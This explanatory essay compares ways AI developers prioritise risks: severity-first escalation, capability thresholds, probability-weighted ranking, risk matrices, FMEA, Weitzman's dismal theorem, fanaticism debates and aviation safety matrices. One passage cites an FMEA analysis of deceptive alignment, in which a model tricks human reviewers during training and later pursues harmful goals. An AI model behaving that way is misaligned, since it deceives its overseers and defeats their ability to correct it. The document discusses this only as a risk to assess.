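# Severity-first escalation, capability thresholds and probability-weighted ranking of AI risks

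## Three rules for deciding which AI risks get attention first

Risk prioritisation means deciding which identified risks to deal with first. A company that builds AI models may have dozens on its list, from a chatbot that gives bad medical advice to a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. It cannot study them all closely or build every safeguard at once. Three rules offer ways to choose. Severity-first escalation sends every risk that could be catastrophic to senior people, however unlikely it looks. A capability threshold makes predetermined safeguards compulsory once a model can do a specified dangerous thing. Probability-weighted ranking orders risks by likelihood times severity, and the company starts with the highest-ranked.

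### The register and the decision it serves

Organisations usually keep such a list in a risk register. *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives a typical template. Each row holds one risk. The columns give its description, likelihood, impact, a rating that combines the previous two, the planned response and its cost, a status, a priority, and the name of the owner responsible for the risk. The template is for cybersecurity teams, but an AI company can use the same columns.

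An entry in a risk register needs enough detail for someone to estimate the risk. In the NIST guide's example, "I'm worried about floods" is too vague to analyse, but a storm surge that floods the data centre, ruins critical file servers and interrupts the business has a cause, a path and a loss that can be estimated. An AI company that writes only "misuse" is being just as vague. A workable entry would state who misuses the model, to do what, past which safeguard, and who gets hurt. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) adds that a register should record the assumptions and methods behind its entries, and how the entries have changed between versions. These records matter for AI because a new model or a new connection to outside tools can make last quarter's entry wrong.

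For every row, someone has to decide who must look at it, how soon, and what the company must do before taking the next step that is costly or hard to undo, such as a large training run or a public release. The NIST template allows four responses: accept the risk, transfer part of it (through insurance, say), mitigate it, or avoid it by dropping the activity. *Prioritizing Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, 2025) points out that an organisation that ignores a risk has in effect accepted it. It also warns that lower-level managers may accept serious risks without senior leaders knowing. Escalation guards against this by passing an entry to a more senior decision-maker, who must act on it or formally accept it.

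### The terms

A hazard is a condition or event that could lead to harm. For example, a model that can write working malware is a hazard even if nobody ever uses it to write any.

Severity is how bad the harm would be if it happened. Analysts measure it in deaths, injuries or money, or sort it into bands such as "minor" and "catastrophic". It can also depend on whether the harm is permanent. The risk lexicon of OPSS, the UK product safety regulator, describes European guidelines with four severity categories that depend partly on whether an injured person can recover.

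Likelihood is the probability of the harm over a stated period, given as a number or a band. The period matters because a 1 per cent chance each year comes to nearly 10 per cent over a decade, and a register that mixes annual and ten-year figures can rank risks in the wrong order. Statisticians use "likelihood" in a narrower technical sense, but in risk management it means the same as probability, and the *Society for Risk Analysis Glossary* (Aven, Ben-Haim and colleagues, 2018) defines it that way.

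Expected harm combines likelihood and severity. It is the probability of each possible outcome multiplied by the size of the harm, summed over the outcomes:

expected harm = p₁ × h₁ + p₂ × h₂ + … + pₙ × hₙ

Suppose a company's AI service has a 10 per cent chance this year of a failure that costs customers $1 million, and a 1 per cent chance of one that costs them $20 million. The expected harm is $100,000 from the first failure and $200,000 from the second, so the rarer failure accounts for two-thirds of the $300,000 total. The NIST guides call probability multiplied by harm "exposure".

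A tail risk is a very harmful outcome with a low estimated probability. Expected harm can describe such a risk poorly. If there is a one in 100,000 chance each year that 100,000 people die, the expected harm is one death a year, but nearly every year would bring no deaths and one might bring 100,000. Aven and colleagues accept expected consequences as one measure of risk, and caution that they are informative for large populations and for individual risk "but not otherwise". Expected harm is more informative for road deaths, which average out over a country and a decade, than for a single catastrophe.

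Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. A risk register needs to state whether its scores describe risk before or after safeguards, because the same hazard can look alarming before them and routine after. AI developers also measure marginal risk, which is the risk that one developer's model adds to what other available models already pose. Ziosi and colleagues note that if each company measures from its competitors' latest models, total risk can climb even though each addition looks small.

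### The rules as procedures

Under severity-first escalation, senior managers draw a line on the severity scale, such as "1,000 deaths or more from one event", before anyone scores an entry in the risk register. For each entry, the person who keeps the register writes down the worst outcome that could credibly follow from the hazard. If that outcome is at or above the line, the entry goes to a named senior decision-maker by a set date, and that person must either order action or sign an acceptance of the risk. Likelihood does not affect whether an entry is escalated, so a safeguard can end the escalation only if it limits how bad the outcome could get, not if it only makes the harm rarer.

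A capability threshold applies to a model, whereas severity-first escalation applies to a row. The company defines an ability precisely enough to test for it, such as giving a novice effective help towards making a biological weapon, and specifies the safeguards it requires. It then tests each new model at set points. If the results show the ability, or can no longer rule it out, those safeguards must be in place before the next step of development or release. If the results rule it out, the rule requires nothing more until the next round of tests. If anyone considers severity and likelihood, they do so earlier, when choosing which abilities need a threshold. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the developers whose safety frameworks work this way.

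A capability threshold is easy to confuse with a risk threshold or a training-compute threshold. A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that an organisation will accept. In an example from *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), a model must not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. A training-compute threshold is based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Koessler and colleagues would use compute only as a first filter for models that need a closer look. The main reason is that better data and better algorithms can make a model more capable with no increase in compute (*Intolerable Risk Threshold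 Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

Probability-weighted ranking needs an estimate of likelihood and severity for every row, with all likelihoods covering the same period and all severities in the same unit. Staff multiply the two, or sum the products where a hazard has several possible outcomes, and sort the rows from largest to smallest result. A risk matrix, the grid of likelihood and severity bands familiar from aviation, is a coarser way to do the same with labels instead of numbers. In the simplest budgeting method that Quinn and colleagues describe in their guide to priorities, managers go down the sorted list, adding up the cost of each response until the money runs out.

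The guide treats the sorted list as a starting point. Managers may move rows up or down, for instance because a failure would break a promise to customers, and a row's priority does not determine when engineers will deal with it. The size of a risk also differs from the value of working on it. If a year of effort would barely reduce the largest risk, and a week would eliminate a smaller one, expected harm falls faster when engineers address the smaller one first. A company that wants the ranking to guide its spending therefore needs to estimate the expected harm from each risk, how much each response would reduce it, and what that response would cost.

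### Who must look, when safeguards are due, where effort goes

The three rules suit different decisions, so they conflict less than they appear to. Severity-first escalation determines who must look at a risk. A capability threshold determines when safeguards are due. Probability-weighted ranking determines where additional money or staff time goes.

Two invented entries show how the three rules can lead to different decisions. In entry A, a model that answers health questions sometimes gives wrong dosage advice, and staff expect this to cause five deaths a year, in separate incidents. In entry B, a model helps an attacker kill 100,000 people, and staff put the chance of this at one in 100,000 a year. Probability-weighted ranking places A above B because A has five expected deaths a year and B has one. Severity-first escalation sends B to the senior decision-maker because it exceeds the line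 of 1,000 deaths from one event, and leaves A with its owner. A capability threshold for weapons assistance may require no action this month if tests have ruled out that ability in the current model.

A company could act on all of these results at once. Engineers would start on the dosage problem, a senior executive would have to act on entry B or sign for it, and the model could be released without extra weapons safeguards until a later test showed it needed them. The results conflict only when a company uses one rule for every decision. If probability-weighted ranking also decides what executives see, entry B will be too low on the list to reach them. If severity-first escalation also sets the budget, every catastrophic entry has an equal claim to funding, and the company has no way to order them.

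Capability thresholds leave a different gap, because a hazard that no test measures cannot trigger them. Ziosi and colleagues give the example of risks to fundamental rights, which tests of a model's performance do not reveal. Severity-first escalation also misses some risks that senior people should see. Five deaths a year in entry A would never reach its severity line, but most boards would want to hear about them. A company that uses the rule needs a second way to escalate losses that are steady and individually small.

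### What each rule needs

Severity-first escalation requires the least of the three rules, only a severity estimate for each row and an agreed line for escalation. It still involves some judgement of probability, because with enough imagination almost any hazard can end in catastrophe. Whoever fills in the severity column has to decide which scenarios are credible, and that means roughly judging their likelihood. The rule also takes up senior people's time, which is scarce. Quinn and colleagues say in the priorities guide that not every risk decision about a single system should go to top leadership, but a line set too low would send most of them there.

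A capability threshold depends on a good test. When a model fails a test, the developer has to know whether the model lacks the ability or the testers failed to bring it out. Even a perfect test would measure only part of the risk. Koessler and colleagues note that it would leave out how many people want to misuse the model, how capable and determined they are, and how well society has prepared. They still find capabilities easier to evaluate than risk, and recommend that companies for now rely mainly on capability thresholds and use risk thresholds to help set them.

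Probability-weighted ranking requires the most information of the three rules, and likelihood is the hardest input to estimate for AI. Severity is also uncertain, but an analyst can reason about it from the scenario, by asking how many people a failed power grid or an outbreak would affect. There is much less evidence about how likely the scenario is. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, an issue brief from an industry body of AI developers, contrasts AI with aviation, where regulators can set acceptable probabilities of failure because they have empirical data and understand how aircraft fail. AI developers have little historical data, their systems may fail in ways nobody has seen, and the harm depends on how people and institutions respond.

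Entry B's rank depends on that number. At one chance in 100,000 a year, it ranks well below the dosage errors, but at one in 10,000 its expected harm is ten deaths a year and it moves to the top of the list. No one can tell which figure is right, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes to check them against.

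## Ranking risks by likelihood times severity

Few organisations record a probability such as one in 100,000 in their risk registers; staff usually sort likelihood and severity into numbered bands and multiply the two band numbers. People often read the result as expected harm, but it can rank risks differently from multiplying the actual probability by the actual harm, and rare catastrophes are among the risks that fall furthest in the ranking.

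### From bands to a sorted list

Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, breaks the method into five steps. Assessors choose the factors that matter, rate each hazard on each factor, combine the ratings into a score, rank the scores, and decide which risks to reduce. The factors are nearly always likelihood and severity, sometimes with a third for how well people can control or detect the problem.

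Each likelihood or severity rating covers a band of values. In one example from the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*, a likelihood band runs from one chance in 100,000 to one in 10,000 a year, and a severity band runs from one to ten deaths or the equivalent in injuries. Each of the 25 cells in a five-by-five matrix has a score, a colour or a priority.

AI security teams also score risks this way. *STRIDE-AI* (2026), a method for assessing generative AI systems, scores likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplies them. An attack gets a likelihood of 1 if it takes significant resources and no public tools exist for it, and 5 if automated tools let almost anyone carry it out. *CORTEX* (2025) sets likelihood by how often similar events appear in a database of AI incidents, so an emerging risk may start at 1 or 2 out of 5.

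Staff then sort the scores and set cut-offs. In Krisper's illustration, a score of 1 to 5 is low, 6 to 10 is medium and 11 to 15 is high. Krisper finds that organisations often choose such cut-offs for simplicity, and that they then determine which risks get attention.

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a method common in manufacturing, adds detection as a third factor. Engineers list the ways a part or process can fail and score each from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detection, where a high detection score means the failure would probably go unnoticed. They multiply the three scores to get the risk priority number, which runs from 1 to 1,000.

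The *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), a radiotherapy report, still uses the risk priority number. Moving from rank 1 to rank 2 on its frequency scale doubles the frequency of a failure, from 0.01 to 0.02 per cent. The same move on its detection scale multiplies the chance that a failure goes unnoticed by 20, from 0.01 to 0.2 per cent. Either move doubles the risk priority number.

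### Why multiplied bands push rare catastrophes down

Suppose the bands on both axes rise by a factor of ten. Likelihood band 1 stands for one chance in 100,000 a year and band 5 for one in ten. Severity band 1 stands for one death and band 5 for 10,000. For an entry in likelihood band i and severity band j,

expected deaths per year = 10ⁱ⁻⁶ × 10ʲ⁻¹ = 10ⁱ⁺ʲ⁻⁷

Expected harm therefore depends only on the sum of the band numbers. Ranking by their product gives a different order, as four cells show.

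| Likelihood band, severity band | Chance per year | Deaths | Expected deaths per year | Bands multiplied | Bands added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 0.1 | 5 | 6 |
| 3, 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 | 9 | 6 |
| 5, 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 5 | 6 |
| 2, 3 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 | 6 | 5 |

The rare catastrophe in the first row and the middling risk in the second have equal expected harm, but the catastrophe scores 5 and the middling risk scores 9. The risk in the last row also scores higher than the catastrophe, though its expected harm is a tenth as large. Among pairs of numbers with the same sum, the product is largest when the two are equal, so multiplication favours risks in the middle of the matrix over both rare, severe harms and frequent, minor ones.

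An entry in the lowest likelihood band can score at most 5 out of 25, so it would count as low under Krisper's cut-offs however many people it might kill. Longer scales make the distortion larger. With ten bands on each axis, again rising by factors of ten, an entry at (1, 10) scores 10 and an entry at (3, 4) scores 12, although the second entry's expected harm is 10,000 times smaller.

This happens because the band numbers are logarithms, and adding the logarithms of two quantities is equivalent to multiplying the quantities. Adding the band numbers ranks risks correctly here because likelihood and severity rise by the same factor per band. If severity rose by a factor of 100 per band and likelihood by a factor of 10, each severity band would have to count double.

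Multiplying band numbers works when the bands have equal width, such as 0 to 20 per cent and 20 to 40 per cent, because the band number then grows roughly in line with the quantity. But equal-width bands are poorly suited to tail risks, because they put a one-in-a-billion chance and a one-in-six chance in the same bottom band.

Krisper objects to both operations because band numbers are labels that only establish an order, like the words "high" and "moderate". The objection holds for bands defined only in words. Where each band's numerical limit is a constant multiple of the one before, adding the band numbers is a legitimate approximation. Krisper describes a working example in ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard, where engineers add their ratings for severity, exposure and controllability, all on logarithmic scales.

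Well-chosen cut-offs can also fix a small matrix. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) multiplies two three-level ratings but uses the product only to assign a category: 1 and 2 are low, 3 and 4 medium, and 6 and 9 high. Adding the ratings would give the same categories, because the rare, severe cell (1, 3) is in medium with (2, 2). No cut-off can do this on a five-by-five matrix. Addition ranks (1, 5) above (2, 3), but their products are 5 and 6, so a cut-off can at best put them in the same category.

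### When the top band has no upper limit

The highest severity band often has a lower limit but no upper limit. Krisper compares a car that leaks half a litre of oil every week with a plane that leaks 100 litres every six months. A leak of 0.1 to 1 litre scores 2 for severity, and a leak of more than 10 litres scores 4. A weekly leak scores 3 for frequency, and a yearly leak scores 1. If assessors put the plane in the yearly band, multiplying severity by frequency gives the plane 4 and the car 6, even though the plane leaks 200 litres a year and the car leaks 26. The plane would still score 4 if it leaked 10,000 litres each time.

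An AI developer's register can contain far wider gaps. If the top band begins at 10,000 deaths, an event that kills 10,000 people gets the same severity score as one that kills 100 million, even though at equal likelihood the second has 10,000 times the expected harm. *STRIDE-AI* gives its top impact score to both a leak of personal data and a complete bypass of a model's safety measures. A model without those measures might help with an attack that kills thousands, but the bypass still can't score higher than the leak.

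Some scales leave out the size of the harm. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) describes how the chip maker NVIDIA scores AI hazards. Likelihood runs from 1 to 4. Severity is the sum of two ratings, one for how long the harm lasts and one for how fast it sets in. Observability is the sum of ratings for how detectable and how predictable the hazard is. The product of the three scores runs from 1 to 64.

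The severity rating leaves out the number of people harmed. A very unlikely hazard can score at most 16, even if it is permanent, instantaneous, hidden and random. A frequent hazard that is equally hidden and random also scores 16 if its effects are gradual and soon pass. As a separate safeguard, NVIDIA puts frontier models in the top risk category before anyone scores their hazards, and an independent committee must approve the detailed assessment.

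An open-ended likelihood band produces the opposite error. In another of Krisper's examples, one kind of spill releases an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another releases ten pounds once a week. Both count as "frequent" under the US military's MIL-STD-882C matrix, so only severity separates them. The weekly spill gets the higher rating, even though the small spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week.

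### Cox's proof and the replies to it

Cox (2008) found in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that a typical risk matrix, even when everyone uses it as intended, can correctly and unambiguously rank fewer than 10 per cent of randomly chosen pairs of hazards by likelihood times severity. It can give very different risks the same rating, and can rate the smaller of two risks higher.

The reason is geometric, as Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains. On a graph with severity on the horizontal axis and likelihood on the vertical axis, each from 0 to 1, points with equal expected harm lie on a downward-sloping curve, because a more severe hazard must be less likely for severity times likelihood to stay the same. The edges of a matrix's cells are horizontal or vertical, so no grid can follow these curves.

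Cox then set three conditions that a red, yellow and green matrix should meet. Every risk in a red cell should exceed every risk in a green one. A risk that grows in likelihood and severity should pass through a cell of another colour between green and red. Risks of equal size should get the same colour, at least at the extremes, because no grid can achieve this everywhere. Only one colouring of a three-by-three matrix meets all three conditions, and the same is true of a four-by-four matrix. In both, the whole bottom row and left column are green.

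A matrix that meets Cox's conditions rates even a catastrophe as green if it falls in the bottom row, which contains the least likely hazards. This is because the lowest likelihood band extends down to zero, so the cell for catastrophes in that band includes some with almost no expected harm.

If the lowest band instead stops at, say, one in 100,000, and the severity bands rise by factors of ten, everything in the rare, catastrophic cell can have more expected harm than anything in the green corner, so colouring that cell red is consistent. A lower limit on the likelihood scale therefore matters as much as an upper limit on the severity scale. Levine (2012), in *Improving risk matrices*, likewise recommends logarithmic axes because they separate hazards of widely different sizes. In practice, matrices are often less careful than this. A review of oil-industry papers, summarised in the petroleum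 engineering magazine JPT, found that most contained inconsistently coloured matrices, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones.

Cox's most quoted result is that a matrix can do worse than random choice. This happens when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, so that worse hazards are rarer. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, set out the example. The matrix has two bands per axis. Low frequency with low severity counts as low risk, one high and one low as medium, and two highs as high. The hazards all satisfy

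frequency = z − severity

Suppose each hazard's frequency and severity add up to 0.75, and a risk matrix divides each axis at 0.5. A hazard with severity 0.4 and frequency 0.35 is rated low risk, and its expected harm is 0.14. A hazard with severity 0.1 and frequency 0.65 is rated medium risk, but its expected harm is only 0.065. Every medium hazard in this example has less expected harm than every low one, so the matrix ranks all such pairs wrongly, while a coin toss would rank about half of them correctly.

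Vatanpour and colleagues expect frequency and severity to be negatively correlated often, because organisations work hardest to make severe hazards rare. They tested a risk matrix on Canadian data from 1987 to 1996 covering twelve hazards from tainted blood, including HIV and hepatitis. The correlation was −0.81. The matrix still separated medium from low risks correctly on the observed data, although the low category covered a thousandfold range.

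Reversals appeared only after the researchers generated extra hazards from a curve fitted to the data. The matrix rated two of these as medium, with estimated risks of 0.21 and 0.50, but rated a real virus as low, with an estimated risk of 10. The researchers concluded that the fault was real but limited in practice, and that a matrix should inform decisions but not determine them. Their data is weak evidence about catastrophes because no observed hazard reached the high or very high category.

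Other replies defend narrower uses of risk matrices. Talbot (2018), a risk practitioner, accepts that matrices can mislead when inexperienced or biased people use them, but values them for getting quick results in a workshop and for presenting data. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) proposes using a matrix to turn probability forecasts into graded public warnings, so that forecasters can check them against events.

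Redesigning the matrix can also help readers compare risks. In the Winton Centre study *Which risk should I fix?*, people who used a matrix with logarithmic scales and cells that grow with the risk answered 11 of 18 comparison questions correctly. The UK government used this design in its 2020 National Risk Register. Krisper would drop matrices and have assessors estimate ranges, simulate the outcomes, and compare the results with the losses the organisation will tolerate.

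### Carmakers replace the risk priority number

In 2019, the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG) in the United States and the German car industry association, VDA, merged their manuals into one FMEA handbook, which AIAG (2019) announced that June. The handbook replaces the risk priority number with an "action priority" (VDA QMC, 2023).

In training slides, AIAG and VDA (2019) explain that the old number weights severity, occurrence and detection equally, and cannot distinguish the many combinations that come to 80. In an example from Quality Digest (2020), one failure scores 10 for severity, 8 for occurrence and 3 for detection, while another scores 3, 8 and 10. Both sets of scores multiply to 240, even though the first failure can kill a customer and the second can only annoy one. Carmakers had already addressed this problem with a rule that any failure with a severity of 9 or 10 needed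 attention, whatever its overall score.

The handbook ranks risks with a table that gives most weight to severity, then to occurrence, then to detection. Engineers look up a risk's three scores in the table to get a priority of high, medium or low. If the priority is high, the team must recommend an action or document why the existing controls are acceptable, according to *FMEA AP (Action Priority)*, a guide by the software vendor Relyence. Escalation involves a similar choice between acting on a risk and signing to accept it. SAE International's engineering standard *J1739* (2021) has since added this ranking method.

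The designers of a table can assign any priority to any cell, so they don't have to calculate priorities with a formula. A table is still a weaker rule than severity-first escalation because occurrence and detection also affect the priority.

The change is relevant to AI because some researchers propose using FMEA to assess AI risks. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) applies the method to deceptive alignment, in which training rewards a model for outputs that trick human reviewers, and the model later pursues harmful goals. The paper rates severity as catastrophic, occurrence as low and the chance of detection as extremely low, and concludes that the resulting extreme score justifies heavy investment. A risk priority number might not support that conclusion, because scores of 10, 2 and 10 multiply to 200, which is lower than the 216 for a failure that scores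 6 on all three.

### Expected harm with real magnitudes

None of these faults arises when staff multiply actual probabilities by actual harms. Suppose a company adds an entry for an AI catastrophe that kills everyone, about eight billion people. It would score 5 out of 25 on a five-by-five matrix, but at one chance in 100,000 a year, its expected harm is 80,000 deaths a year, compared with five from the dosage errors in entry A. Even at one chance in a billion, its expected harm would be eight deaths a year, and it would still rank above the dosage errors.

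With real magnitudes the danger is that tail risks take over the ranking. The economist Martin Weitzman gave this problem its best-known mathematical form. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, starts from a society whose future consumption C is uncertain, with today's consumption set at 1. The poorer people are, the more an extra unit is worth to them. Weitzman asks how much they should give up today for one certain extra unit in the future:

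E[M] = β × E[C^(−η)] = β × E[e^(−ηY)], where Y = ln C

Here β discounts the future and η, a positive number, measures aversion to risk. If Y is normally distributed with a known spread, the answer is finite. In reality, people must estimate the spread from a limited number of observations.

Allowing for that uncertainty turns the normal distribution into a Student-t distribution, which is almost the same in the middle but has fatter tails. The probability of a disaster then falls as a power of its size, while the value of an extra unit of consumption rises exponentially with its size. Their product grows without bound, so E[M] is infinite for any finite amount of data.

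Weitzman removes the infinity by putting a floor under consumption. The height of the floor depends on a parameter, λ, which represents how much consumption a society would give up to lower its risk of destruction. The dismal theorem is that, for any finite amount of evidence, E[M] grows without limit as λ does. A cost-benefit analysis can therefore depend mainly on λ, which nobody knows how to set. With η at 2, λ at 1,000 and a 0.5 per cent chance of a catastrophe that ends life, people should be willing to give up about 83 per cent of their consumption to avoid it.

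Weitzman acknowledges that the theorem does not matter where prior knowledge limits the total damage, and that it matters less for asteroids, because their orbits and past collisions provide a good deal of evidence about the odds. He lists "runaway computer systems" among other possible catastrophes but does not analyse them, and he considers climate change more critical. In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, Nordhaus (2009) agrees that the choice of probability distribution is important, but finds that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many uncertain situations do not meet.

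In a risk register that counts deaths among people alive today, expected harm cannot be infinite, because deaths cannot exceed the current population. Weitzman argues that any such limit replaces infinity with a large number that depends on where the limit is set. An AI company's top-ranked risk may therefore depend on whether someone entered "millions" or "everyone" in the severity column.

### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

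Philosophers disagree about whether to follow expected value this far, and they call the willingness to do so fanaticism. *Tiny probabilities of great value* defines it as the view that any chance of a benefit, however small, is better than any sure benefit if the uncertain benefit is large enough. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, also consider versions for bad outcomes, which are the ones that matter for a risk register.

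A series of small steps shows why the view is hard to reject. Most people would say that a 99 per cent chance of ten deaths is worse than the certain death of one person. A 98 per cent chance of 100 deaths seems worse still. After 1,000 steps of this kind, the probability is about one in 23,000 and the number of deaths is a one followed by a thousand zeros.

Someone who accepts every step and ranks options consistently must judge that remote chance worse than one certain death. Beckstead and Thomas call this view reckless. Someone who rejects a step must hold that, at some point, a minute fall in probability outweighs any increase in harm, however large. They call this view timid. The remaining option is to deny that if A is worse than B, and B is worse than C, then A must be worse than C.

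*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) argues that rejecting fanaticism has worse implications than accepting it. People who reject it must turn down trade-offs that look attractive. They must also either rank pairs of gambles with the same structure inconsistently or let tiny differences in probability decide the ranking. Their rankings will depend on remote events that their choice cannot affect, such as what happened in ancient Egypt. They will also often fail to rank gambles the way they already know they would if they learned more. In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson later defended the argument about ancient Egypt against two critics.

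Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, argues for treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever the stakes. Philosophers call this Nicolausian discounting, after Nicolaus Bernoulli, who proposed it in 1714 (*Some thoughts on fanaticism*). In the St. Petersburg game, for example, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the prize doubles with each toss. The expected prize is infinite, so a player who maximises expected value should pay any price to play, and will almost certainly end up poor.

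Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* gives a different reason for sometimes rounding very small probabilities to zero. Evidence is usually too coarse to give very improbable outcomes a definite probability. Weitzman draws the opposite conclusion from the same fact, arguing that the vaguer a tail probability is, the fatter the tail may be and the riskier it is to ignore.

Weitzman's argument is the stronger one when a vague probability could be high enough to matter. If the evidence for an AI catastrophe is consistent with both a one-in-a-million and a one-in-1,000 chance, rounding to zero ignores the possibility that should worry the company most. Rounding is easier to defend when the only reason to put the probability above zero is that nobody can prove it is zero.

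Discounting also creates a practical problem in a register. If staff ignore any entry below one in a million a year, they could split a catastrophe with a probability of one in 10,000 into 1,000 detailed scenarios of one in ten million each, and then ignore them all. Any such cut-off should apply to the combined probability of related entries.

A position between the two camps is to leave some options unranked, so that a gamble on a tiny probability is neither rationally required nor rationally forbidden. Christian Tarsney suggests that skeptics of fanaticism take this position, according to a summary of his work against anti-fanaticism.

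### Which faults belong to the scores

Critics are right that likelihood times severity ranks catastrophes too low when the numbers multiplied are band scores. Those scores are logarithms, so they should be added, not multiplied. An open-ended top band makes the problem worse by hiding how large the harm could be. A company can fix both problems without settling any philosophical question. It can replace the scores with numerical ranges for probability and harm. If it keeps a matrix, it can give the bands definite limits and a constant ratio, then add the scores.

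Ranking by expected harm can also put a catastrophe low on the list, as it did with entry B. The arithmetic is correct, so anyone who objects to the ranking must hold that 100,000 deaths in one event are worse than the same number spread over many years. Expected harm gives no weight to that difference.

Ranking by expected value can also fail in the opposite way, by placing one remote catastrophe above every other risk. Multiplying likelihood and severity bands hides this failure by capping any rare event's score, so better scoring makes it more visible.

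## How aviation treats hazards that could be catastrophic

Aviation usually takes likelihood into account, even for hazards that could destroy an aircraft. In its risk matrices, likelihood determines whether such a hazard stops an operation or only needs a manager's consent, and the US regulator lets its staff leave out catastrophes below a set probability. Advocates of severity-first escalation often cite aviation as the industry that already gives these hazards the fullest treatment however unlikely they are, which is mostly wrong. The claim does hold for one rule of airliner design, under which no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however rare that failure is.

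### The catastrophic column in ICAO's matrix

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets standards for civil aviation, gives an example of a risk matrix in the fourth edition of its *Safety Management Manual* (Doc 9859, 2018).

The matrix has five severity bands. "Catastrophic" means multiple deaths or a destroyed aircraft. "Hazardous" covers serious injury, major damage, or a crew too overloaded to be relied on. "Major" includes lesser injuries and serious incidents, "minor" includes nuisances and the use of emergency procedures, and "negligible" means few consequences. Assessors choose the band by considering the worst foreseeable situation, meaning the worst that a reasonable person could have expected.

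The likelihood bands run from "frequent" to "extremely improbable", which means almost inconceivable. Each combination then falls into one of three regions.

| Likelihood | Catastrophic (A) | Hazardous (B) | Major (C) | Minor (D) | Negligible (E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (5) | Intolerable | Intolerable | Intolerable | Tolerable | Tolerable |
| Occasional (4) | Intolerable | Intolerable | Tolerable | Tolerable | Tolerable |
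| Remote (3) | Intolerable | Tolerable | Tolerable | Tolerable | Acceptable |
| Improbable (2) | Tolerable | Tolerable | Tolerable | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Extremely improbable (1) | Tolerable | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |

No cell in the catastrophic column is acceptable. Even 1A, a catastrophe that is almost inconceivable, is only tolerable, so severity alone sets a minimum rating. Beyond that minimum, the rating depends on likelihood, and a catastrophe goes from tolerable to intolerable when its likelihood rises from "improbable" to "remote".

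The same floor applies to the two most frequent rows, though, where no cell is acceptable either. A frequent event with few consequences (5E) therefore gets the same label as an almost inconceivable crash (1A). If A counts as 5 and E as 1, the table is nearly symmetrical between severity and likelihood. The one exception gives likelihood more weight, because 4E is tolerable while its mirror image, 1B, is acceptable. ICAO's example therefore gives severity no extra weight. Organisations can change this, since ICAO tells them to adapt the matrix to their own needs.

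The likelihood bands would work poorly for a new technology because they refer to past events. A "remote" event "has occurred rarely", while an "improbable" one is "not known to have occurred". A kind of AI catastrophe that had never happened would therefore count as "improbable" and be placed in cell 2A, even if experts thought it fairly likely. ICAO does tell assessors to consider how good their data is before they decide what is tolerable.

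### Who must sign, and what must happen

The organisation must reduce an intolerable risk at once or stop the activity, and no manager can accept the risk under any circumstances. For a tolerable risk, the manual adds only that it "may require management decision to accept the risk". An acceptable risk needs no further safeguards.

ICAO's *Use of the Risk Matrix* (2023), a later guide for safety staff, is stricter about the middle region. An organisation should tolerate a risk there only if senior managers accept it after weighing costs and benefits. If the risk stays in that region after safeguards are in place, staff ask whether it is as low as reasonably practicable, meaning that reducing it further would take more effort than the improvement justifies, and then record the decision.

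Under this guidance, every potentially catastrophic hazard needs either action or senior acceptance, as it would under severity-first escalation. But the middle region contains 12 of the 25 cells, so senior managers would also receive many hazards that could not kill anyone.

The guide gives the example of an airline that stored its aircraft during the COVID-19 pandemic and missed critical maintenance. Malfunctions on the first flights are very probable and could be hazardous, so the risk falls in cell 4B, which is intolerable. The airline keeps the aircraft on the ground until it knows their condition and has finished the overdue work. It may also run test flights before selling tickets. These steps can move the risk into the tolerable or even the acceptable region.

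A planned safeguard does not lower the score. If the safeguard is training, the likelihood stays the same until everyone has completed the course. ICAO also lists errors that inspectors often find. Some staff start from the region they want and adjust definitions or data until no action is needed. Others score only a harmless consequence and leave out the serious ones. An AI company's staff would face the same temptation shortly before a product launch.

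### The FAA's order

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, gives its staff a matrix in Order 8040.4C, *Safety Risk Management Policy* (2023). Staff must use it for problems that affect more than one branch of the agency, unless the branches agree on another method.

An effect is catastrophic if it kills three or more people, or if it destroys a crewed aircraft and kills at least one. Likelihood has seven bands, most of them a factor of ten wide. The highest starts at one in 100,000 per flight hour, and the lowest covers everything below one in 10 billion. At 10 million flight hours a year, an event in the lowest band would happen less than once in 1,000 years. In the previous version of the order, the FAA (2017) used a single band for every commercial aviation event rarer than once in ten years. Cox showed that a lowest band that runs down to zero mixes very different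 risks, and the finer scale reduces this problem.

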